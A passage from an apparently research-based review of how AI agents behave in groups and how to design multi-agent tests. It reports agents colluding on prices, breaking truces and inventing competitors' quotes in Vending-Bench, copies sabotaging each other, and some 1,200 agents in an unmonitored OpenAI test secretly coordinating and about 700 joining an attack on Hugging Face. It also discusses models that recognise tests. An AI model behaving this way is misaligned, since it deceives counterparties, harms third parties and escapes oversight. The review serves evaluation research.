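The first round, by contrast, is only one of the 5,461 histories, although it can determine everything that follows. Gemini's selfish programs were far more likely to cooperate in the first round than the other models' were, and Willis and colleagues think this is the main reason they did so well together. Such a large difference in welfare would be hard to predict from the averages in the public goods game, which were 14% for Gemini's selfish programs and 8% and 9% for those of the other two models.

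A breakdown by round showed that the tests of single programs did contain the information about the first round. However, Willis and colleagues used the fingerprints to interpret the group results, not to make forecasts. Even a detailed fingerprint covers only four players and seven rounds. Over 20 rounds, four players can produce about 370 billion histories, and for 64 players the number of possible histories has 35 digits.

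In the study, compressing each program's response rule into one number failed. This is not evidence against predicting a group from complete response rules, since each program is itself such a rule.

No model can rewrite its program during play, even when the stock is collapsing. A language-model agent that makes a new decision every round might stop the collapse, or might give up on cooperation earlier. The results for 64 and 256 players therefore apply to large groups of fixed programs and may not hold for large groups of agents that revise their strategies.

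### What users learn to choose

In Willis and colleagues' simulation of 512 users who imitate one another, each user's agent played at least four games per generation. The user then copied the model and instruction of a randomly chosen other user with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings)).

Earnings ran from 0 to 1, and β was 1 in the main experiment. A user copied an equally successful user half the time, and the largest possible gap in earnings raised that probability only to 73%. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs.

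| Game | Group size | Welfare | Public-spirited users | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, public-spirited (43%) |
| Common resource | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

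A group of 64 in which nobody ever cooperates scores 24% in the collective risk game, so the 23% is not a sign of partial success. The tested groups almost never reached the threshold, and the few players who contributed lost their money without gaining anything.

Small groups protect cooperation because some of them consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than most other users. If half of all users are cooperators, one in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperators. For groups of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

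The choice of model also depended on group size. In the resource game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini in groups of four, but only 19% did in groups of 64. A developer who used the small groups to predict the market would have expected the wrong model to dominate.

Willis and colleagues found that large groups did worse than small ones at every setting they tested. Having each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four changed little. In groups of 64, stronger imitation (β = 4) lowered welfare to 1% in the public goods game and 8% in the resource game, while weaker imitation (β = 0.25) raised it to 19% and 24%.

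### The same models in another commons

A result can also fail to carry over when the number of agents stays the same. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a shared battery that partly renews itself. Each group consisted of copies of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3. The GPT and Gemini models had also written programs for Willis and colleagues, but here the models chose their actions directly in each of 24 rounds.

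Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a night and could cover 7.25 kWh from its own daytime surplus. That left the four agents 11 kWh short in total each night, which they could take from the battery or do without. The prompt included an instruction to each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted and a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

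The battery's renewal follows the equation

renewal = r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy stored, K the capacity and r the renewal rate. Renewal is greatest when the battery is half full, at rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that the group's 11 kWh was between 0.8 and 1.2 times this maximum. They then measured how far the reserve fell below the half-full level, on average over a run. A gap of 0 means that it never did, and 1 would mean that it was always empty.

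| Demand relative to maximum renewal | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the battery. With K = 60 and r = 0.611, maximum renewal is 9.17 kWh, so the agents could have prevented this by giving up 1.83 kWh between them, or only about 5% of each agent's nightly use.

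The most telling case is Gemini, whose selfish programs looked after the common resource well in groups of four, while four copies of the model looking after their own supply drained the battery in nine of ten runs. The games differ in several ways that could explain this. In the first game, the rules name a cooperative action, and the stock never shrinks if everybody chooses it. In the second, each agent must work out how much power use is too much. The programs could also use the whole history of play, while the battery agents saw only the current state.

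Like Johnson's capacity ratio, the ratio of demand to renewal is a property of the situation, and it marked the point where all three models began to fail. How badly they failed depended on the model and its settings. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had the models reason for longer at the highest scarcity, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

They also calculated what purely self-interested agents would do. If such agents valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its value now, they preserved the battery at every level of scarcity. At 90%, they drained it about as much as Grok did. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the failure. The models behaved as if they were impatient, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning or a failure to understand renewal could produce the same behavior. Discounting of future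 rewards is on the agent-properties proposal's list, so researchers could measure it in each model alone and check whether Grok is the least patient.

### What developers test before release

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. Anderson reviewed this testing in August 2026 and found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation: Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machine businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. That count is slightly too low, because an earlier Anthropic card had a section on multi-agent search.

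Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports its multi-agent tests, which use web search and programming tasks, under capabilities. Such tests can show whether several agents do a job better than one, but not what happens when agents with different owners compete for the same resource. The card's assessment of catastrophic risks starts from evaluations of individual models.

Vending-Bench Arena is closer to that second situation. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the test's developer, Andon Labs, found that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Yet Anthropic describes Opus 5 in its card as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour.

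The contrast does not prove that only a group test could have found the problem. An agent can lie to a supplier even without rivals, so a test of one agent with a strict profit target might reveal that habit, although breaking a truce requires a second agent. The audit and the business game also gave the model different goals, which may matter as much as the presence of competitors.

Results from the Arena do not necessarily hold for the next model either. Anderson reports that earlier Claude models lied and formed cartels there, which Anthropic attributed partly to training meant to make them resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, but price coordination returned in Opus 5.

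### Groups of agents at work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents doing tasks that resemble real work. In one experiment, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum, chose where to search and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in an assigned part of the code.

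The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per million tokens (9.9 against 3.2), but about half of their 266 were in parts of the projects where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the same code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Anthropic also calls them complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found. The experiment shows that freedom to choose where to search was valuable, but it provides little evidence about what communication added.

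These agents could work without relying on one another. In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a single computer game, so their code had to work together. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes into the common project. The decline was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by not editing one another's files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. All the games were poor, but the effect of group size clearly depended on the model, so testers could not assume that a result from one generation would hold for the next.

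Individual ability predicted group performance especially poorly when agents had to pool what they knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option. Each agent also held facts that the others lacked, and these pointed to the right option when combined. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The single-agent scores were all close to the maximum, so they could not have predicted which groups would do well.

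Anthropic also saw the crowding that appeared in the bar and server games. Agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Price coordination has also appeared in both simple and richer settings. In a basic pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched prices to the penny.

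Other behaviour differed between models. When three copies of a model were told to convert the same software into three different programming languages, copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than the copies in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

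### Two million agents that seldom answer

In all these experiments, the researchers made the agents interact, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members, agents choose whether to interact. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posed as ordinary members, posted tasks there and waited for other agents to respond.

The researchers began with 2,158 very hard exam questions. Agents on Moltbook left no comments on 98.4% of them, and their discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the full set. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering alone, got 7.0% and 15.7% right. This comparison makes the discussions look worse than they were, because the two models had to answer every question and the agents on Moltbook did not. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions got 8.6% right and the two models got 14.3% and 20.0%, which is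 two and four more questions than the discussions.

Two easier tasks show more clearly what went wrong, which is that most posts got no reply. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts over several comments. Agents who tried to solve them were right 11 times out of 12, but 93 of the problems got no reply, so at most 10 received a correct answer. In the third task, an agent only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the others gave a correct next number.

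Even popular posts by ordinary members attracted mostly single replies with little content, so the silence was probably not a reaction to odd questions. A forecast of what Moltbook's members can do together therefore has to include how often they respond at all, which a game cannot measure if every player must move in every round.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The opposite mistake is to assume that agents will not interact. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of cybersecurity skills with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in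 less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The designers meant to evaluate those 1,200 agents individually, but the test became a group experiment. A score from a single-agent evaluation describes one agent's ability only if that agent worked alone. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

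During the attack in OpenAI's test, more than 90% of the agents in contact with the group quickly joined in, while almost every question on Moltbook went unanswered. A likely reason is that the agents in OpenAI's test had more to gain. Most were stuck on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible, and the others could help them, whereas an agent on Moltbook gained nothing by answering a stranger's question.

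We can't infer from the 90% how an average agent would respond to such a group, because most of the agents in the test never made contact, and Anderson thinks those that did were probably already looking for a way to cheat. Contact may have changed their behaviour, or it may have brought together agents that were already inclined to behave this way. A test of single agents on impossible tasks could measure that inclination.

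The conditions were also unusual. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of the attack, and had to reconstruct some of the figures. They showed that agents can form a large group when their developer believes they are separate, but did not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

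## How to design a test of agents that adapt to one another

OpenAI's July test became a group experiment by accident, so nobody had decided beforehand what to measure about the group or what to compare it with. Testers who plan a group experiment can decide both before the first run. Suppose a cloud provider expects 100 agents from several companies to share a server that has 60 places in each round.

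### What to measure and what the agents know

The provider first chooses which joint quantity to measure. The share of overloaded rounds does not measure waste, so the provider also counts empty places. It should write down both measures, and the results that would count as failure, before running the test. A tester who checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

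The provider then decides what the agents will know and observe. The prompt may state or omit the capacity, the number of agents, whether the others run on the same model, and when the test ends. Yao and colleagues note that their results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model, so a tester should publish all three. Trying several wordings of the same instruction is also worthwhile, because one added sentence affected the results of the two-road experiment. The provider should also list every channel through which agents can affect one another, including shared files, because OpenAI's agents passed messages in filenames.

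### Which agents to put together

Which agents to include in the test depends on who controls them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems run by one organisation, platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority, where a tester has to use stand-ins for the unknown co-players.

Self-play, which tests a model with copies of itself, takes the fewest resources. It can show whether the copies all crowd onto the same server, but not how the model performs with partners that behave differently. Testing that requires held-out co-players, which are agents the model has never encountered and its developer could not use for practice.

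*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 such tests for agents that learn by trial and error. Each test combines a substrate (the map and rules of a game) with a background population of unfamiliar agents. Developers may train the tested agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates the effect of playing with unfamiliar agents, because the game is already familiar.

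Leibo and colleagues illustrate the method with a maker of self-driving cars that does not know how popular its cars will be. In resident mode, the maker's cars outnumber the unfamiliar ones, and in visitor mode, its cars are the minority. Universalization mode is a form of self-play in which every car is a copy of the same agent.

They score the tested agents by their average reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst agent often acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained on the test itself. Exploiters are not always a reliable upper limit. For example, in a game where berries grow only if somebody cleans the river, selfish exploiters do badly because nobody cleans.

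Some agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and poorly with unfamiliar ones. In two coordination games, agents rewarded for the whole group's success did about as well in training as agents rewarded only for their own. With unfamiliar co-players, the group-rewarded agents' scores fell closer to those of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and others could exploit them.

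The universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, exposed a different weakness. In a game that requires players to keep two chemical cycles running, one type of agent did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one, because some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

The tester can also use the same tests to measure harm to bystanders by recording the background population's rewards. In a version of the game of Chicken, agents trained for the group's success greatly increased those rewards but made them slightly less equal.

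These tests detect overfitting to familiar partners, but they do not show what happens when both sides keep retraining, because neither the tested agents nor the background population may train further during a test. A tester interested in retraining has to repeat the test after each round.

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. In Concordia, agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens. The 25 teams in a 2024 contest all had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model, so their agents differed only in the code around it. The teams practised on public scenarios covering haggling, strikes, alliances between villages and similar problems. Smith and colleagues then scored the agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

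The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so a developer who tests an agent only with known partners may overestimate it. The contest used a single small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Resident and visitor modes cover only two mixtures of agents. The cloud provider should test more, because a group's behaviour can change suddenly, as it did when a sixteenth copy of the bar rule overfilled the bar. It could start with shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for each model, then add mixtures wherever two neighbouring results differ sharply.

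### Baselines

An overload rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the four-person bar, an overload in 45% of rounds is worse than the rate under independent choice (31.25%) but better than the rate under the symmetric mixed equilibrium (56.8%). A tester who reports only one of these baselines can make the same group look like a failure or a success.

A third baseline, a central planner, shows how much room for improvement remains. A planner who sent exactly two people would avoid overloads and achieve an average payoff of 0, compared with −0.375 for independent choice. On a scale where independent choice scores 0 and the planner scores 1, a group with an average payoff of −0.15 scores (−0.15 + 0.375)/0.375 = 0.6.

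### Estimating a game by simulation

In most real systems, nobody can write down the payoffs, so the tester has to estimate them before calculating an equilibrium. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method for doing this. The tester picks a few strategies, simulates groups of agents that use different combinations of them, records the average payoffs in a table, and analyses the table as a game.

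In this example, four agents share a server. An eager agent submits every job at once, while a cautious one waits after an overload. The table gives invented payoffs, measured as the average number of jobs each agent finishes in a run.

| Eager agents | Each eager agent | Each cautious agent | Group total | Most that any agent gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 240 | 18 |
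| 1 | 78 | 56 | 246 | 10 |
| 2 | 66 | 50 | 232 | 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 44 | 197 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | – | 152 | 6 |

A developer who tests one agent among three cautious ones finds that it finishes 78 jobs if it is eager and 60 if it is cautious. But if all four developers make their agents eager because of this test, each agent finishes only 38.

With three eager agents, no agent gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. An eager agent that switched would drop from 51 jobs to 50, and the cautious agent would drop from 44 to 38. The group finishes 197 jobs, 20% fewer than the 246 that a planner could achieve by allowing only one eager agent.

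The last column is called regret, though it differs from the regret of a learning rule. With two eager agents, regret is only one job, so sampling error could easily hide the difference between this combination and the equilibrium. If an agent's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 jobs, and the tester simulates each combination R times, the standard error of a difference between two averages is

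10 × √(2/R).

Reducing this to half a job takes 800 runs of each combination. With far fewer runs, the tester should report both combinations as possible outcomes, although their totals differ by 35 jobs.

Checking a proposed equilibrium takes less work than filling in the whole table. If the equilibrium has three eager agents, a tester needs only the rows for two, three and four eager agents to confirm that no agent would gain by switching strategy. The full table grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million combinations for 100 agents with five strategies.

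Wellman and colleagues describe a shortcut called deviation-preserving reduction, which treats a large group as a small one. For 100 agents, the tester can follow one agent and divide the other 99 into three blocks of 33, each with a single strategy. With five strategies, the tester then needs only 175 different simulations. The survey reports that Brinkman analysed simulated financial markets with up to 216 agents as games with four or six players, and found that the error was small compared with the markets' natural variation. In the worst case, though, the error can be arbitrarily large. A tester using blocks of 33 could easily miss a change caused by one extra copy of an agent.

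Another shortcut is to estimate payoffs for strategies that nobody has simulated. Wellman and colleagues try this on an auction with three bidders whose strategies are numbers. When all three use 0.3, each earns 51.5. Averaging neighbouring results gives an estimate of 47.85 for a bidder who switches to 0.4, but 10,000 simulated auctions gave 50.48. The estimate is only 5% too low, but it makes the loss from switching look more than three times as large as it is.

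*Game of Phones* (2026) uses the method with language models. It estimates payoffs from simulated conversations between a phone scammer and a "baiter" that tries to counter the scam, then compares the models' choices with the Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium covers only the strategies in the table, so it may no longer hold if an agent invents a new one, and adapting agents may never reach it.

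### How long to run the group

A run has to last long enough for slow changes to appear. A disturbance that grows by 4% a round, like the one among drivers just above the stability limit, takes about 59 rounds to grow tenfold. If the agents keep a limited record of the past, the run should also continue well after its first rounds start to drop out of that record.

The tester can compare attendance in successive blocks of rounds and look for patterns within each block, though even a long calm run cannot prove that a group will stay calm. The tester should record every round, because if attendance alternates between 100 and 0, a log of every second round shows a constant. Runs should also begin from several states, including a full server and an empty one, since some learning rules settle from one starting state and become chaotic from another.

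### Changing one factor at a time

Once the provider has a reference result, it can change one factor, such as the model, the capacity or the delay before agents see the load. This avoids the problem with Mori and Johnson's bar experiments, which varied several factors at once.

The clearest comparison is between two runs that are identical except for the change being tested. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching logs of a normal run and a run with a deliberate fault, but does not yet compare them automatically. Because language models can answer the same prompt differently, the tester needs more than one such pair, and also needs pairs in which nothing was changed, to see how much runs differ without a change.

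Some factors matter only in combination. A delay may cause swings only when there is no spare capacity, for example, so the provider should also test the most important factors together. Testing every combination of five factors with two settings each takes 32 conditions, compared with six for changing one factor at a time.

Introducing faults deliberately is useful because many communication failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced 15 kinds of fault into teams of language-model agents by changing their prompts, rewriting their answers or misdirecting their messages. Their robustness score is the share of previously solved tasks that a team still solves with the fault.

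The table compares two models in two teams. MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed sequence to write software. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends faulty answers back for correction.

| Fault | Team | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information in an agent's answer | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| A plan that cannot be carried out | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| One agent given conflicting roles | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
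| Judge told to trust every answer, and answers corrupted | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |

GPT-5 solved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 in every team when nothing was wrong, but did far worse when the judge had a bad instruction. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 obeying the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged suspicious answers. An ordinary test of how well each model follows instructions would have favoured GPT-5 despite this weakness.

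A team's structure also affects how far errors spread. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares three team structures that include faulty agents. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchy, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two.

Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so their scores mix the effect of the fault with chance. A team with a 50% chance of solving each task would have a robustness score of about 50% even if the fault did nothing. Their agents also cooperated, so the results do not show how rivals would react. To test rivals, the provider could show some agents an outdated figure for the server's load, remove one company's agents, or halve the server's capacity for a few rounds.

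### Counting the evidence

Agents in one run react to the same history, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose N agents play in runs of m agents each, and the results of any two agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent agents. Mori and Johnson's 154 agents came from 43 runs, or about 3.58 agents a run. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth 154/2.29, or about 67 independent agents.

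Adding agents to each run would provide little extra information. With 100 agents in each of the 43 runs, the 4,300 agents would provide only about as much information as 85 independent agents. Adding runs helps much more, because each run adds a new history. The correlation between agents in the same run is seldom known in advance, and it can be negative when one agent takes a place that another then can't have. The safest approach is therefore to calculate one result per run, such as its overload rate, and treat the runs as the data.

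Successive rounds are not independent either. If the correlation between loads in consecutive rounds is 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor with each further round, 500 rounds give about as precise an estimate of average load as 56 independent rounds would.

Raza and colleagues recommend giving every score a bootstrap confidence interval, which shows how much the score varies when a tester repeatedly draws new samples from the data. For group tests, the tester should draw whole runs, because drawing individual agents would break up the groups and usually make the result look too certain.

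### Peaks and recovery

An average can hide the overloads that a provider wants to avoid. Suppose one group of agents requests 50 of the server's 60 places in every round, while another requests 45 in 95% of rounds and 145 in the other 5%. Both groups average 50, but the second sometimes exceeds capacity by 85.

The provider should therefore report how often overloads happen, their average size, the load exceeded in only 1% of rounds, and the longest series of overloads. It should report the highest load together with the number of rounds, because longer tests tend to find higher peaks. Raza and colleagues prevent good averages from hiding serious failures by giving the lowest safety rating to any system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time, whatever its other safety results.

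Detecting rare disasters requires many runs. Forty-three runs without a collapse would rule out only collapse rates above about 6.7%, by the same calculation as for the 300 sampled groups.

Recovery time can differ greatly between groups of agents that look similar in normal use. Suppose agents submit 55 new jobs a round to a server that can process 60, and unfinished jobs wait in a queue. A fault halves the server's capacity for four rounds, leaving a backlog of 4 × (55 − 30) = 100 jobs. After the fault, the server has spare capacity for five jobs a round, so clearing the backlog takes 20 rounds. If agents submit 58 jobs a round instead, the backlog is 112 jobs and the spare capacity is only two jobs a round, so clearing it takes 56 rounds.

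That calculation assumes agents do not react to the delay. If they submit duplicates of waiting jobs, the queue may never clear. The tester should define recovery before the test, for example as ten rounds in a row without a backlog, and report the share of runs that recover by a fixed deadline. Averaging only the runs that recovered would leave out the worst ones.

### An experiment that could settle the main question

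To find out how well single-agent tests predict joint behaviour, researchers would have to make their predictions before running the agents together. They could test a dozen models individually, showing each one invented load records and recording how often it requests a place. They would also measure traits such as patience. They would then publish forecasts for groups that nobody had yet run, including groups that mix models with different response rules.

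A second team would forecast from the situation alone, using the capacity, the number of agents, the payoffs and the prompt, but not the models' identities. A third team would run groups of four agents and extrapolate to 100. Each team would have the same budget and could use results from earlier experiments. The single-agent team would also know the situation, so any advantage over the second team would measure how much the tests of individual models improved its forecasts.

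The invented results below show how to score the forecasts. Each figure is the share of rounds with an overload, and all four groups face the same situation.

| Group | Observed | Forecast from the situation | Forecast from single-agent tests | Forecast from groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 70% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
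| Typical error (root mean square) | – | 22.4 points | 7.9 points | 10.3 points |

If repeated runs show that chance alone shifts the observed rates by about 5 points, even a perfect forecaster would typically be off by about 5 points. In this example, the single-agent tests would have removed most of the avoidable error, which would support the view that joint behaviour can be predicted from individual agents. If the forecast from the situation alone had been just as accurate, testing the models would have added nothing. If only the groups of four had produced good forecasts, the single-agent tests would have missed information that appears only when agents interact. If all three forecasts had been poor, testers would have to run the full group.

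The teams should also forecast rare events. For each group, they could state the probability that the queue grows beyond a fixed limit. Their penalty would be the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the queue passes the limit and 0 if it doesn't. If the queue passed the limit, a team that had said 10% would lose 0.81 points, while one that had said 60% would lose 0.16. Over many groups, teams do best under this rule by stating the probabilities they believe.

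After scoring the forecasts once, the researchers could update some models or let users switch between them, then score the same forecasts again. This would show how long a forecast remains useful when agents adapt between runs as well as within them.

No published study appears to have compared all three kinds of forecast on the same groups, but several have done part of this. Flint and colleagues probed one model to predict how populations of its copies would behave, and De Marzo and colleagues predicted the behavior of such populations from a fitted response curve. Neither study mixed different models in a group or compared competing forecasts. Ezaki and colleagues calculated losses on a server from the situation, assuming that every agent would choose the same option.

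The Concordia contest comes closest to testing a forecast based on the situation. Before it began, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as persuasion or negotiation. Statistical models that used these labels, the setting and the agent's role predicted scores significantly better than a constant guess. However, Smith and colleagues fitted these models to contest scores and inferred the agents' abilities from the same scores. They did not test whether measurements of an agent on its own could have predicted its results.

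### Cost, changing populations and models that recognise a test

Group tests take a lot of computation. Thirty runs with 100 agents and 200 rounds require 600,000 decisions to test one mixture under one set of conditions. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) adds that a tester who simulates every combination needs a completely new table of payoffs whenever the environment changes. Records from normal use generally cannot replace the simulations, because some of the combinations the tester needs may never have occurred.

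The provider can save money by starting with single-agent and small-group tests, then running large-group tests only where the forecasts from those tests differ or where failure would be serious. But the forecasts could all be wrong in the same way, so the provider should also run some large-group tests chosen at random. If these produce results the forecasts missed, the smaller tests are not good enough for that system.

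A changing population is harder to deal with, since a test's results apply only to the agents that took part. The provider can test a range of mixtures, as Leibo and colleagues do for the car maker, and state the range in which its conclusions hold. It can then monitor the real mixture and repeat the test when a model changes, a new company joins or the load moves outside the forecast range. In an open environment, the provider may not know which models are present, and may be able to detect a change in the mixture only through changes in the load.

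A test can be invalid if the models recognise it and behave differently. To check for this, the provider can present the same choices once as a game and once as ordinary work, such as scheduling a customer's jobs, and compare the results. One agent may also tell the others that they are in a test, so a thousand agents in one run might all change their behaviour together. This is another reason to count each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

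If models behave unusually well both alone and in test groups, the single-agent forecasts in the forecasting experiment could be accurate for every test group but wrong once people use the system. The researchers would therefore have to publish some forecasts for a system in ordinary use and score them against its records.
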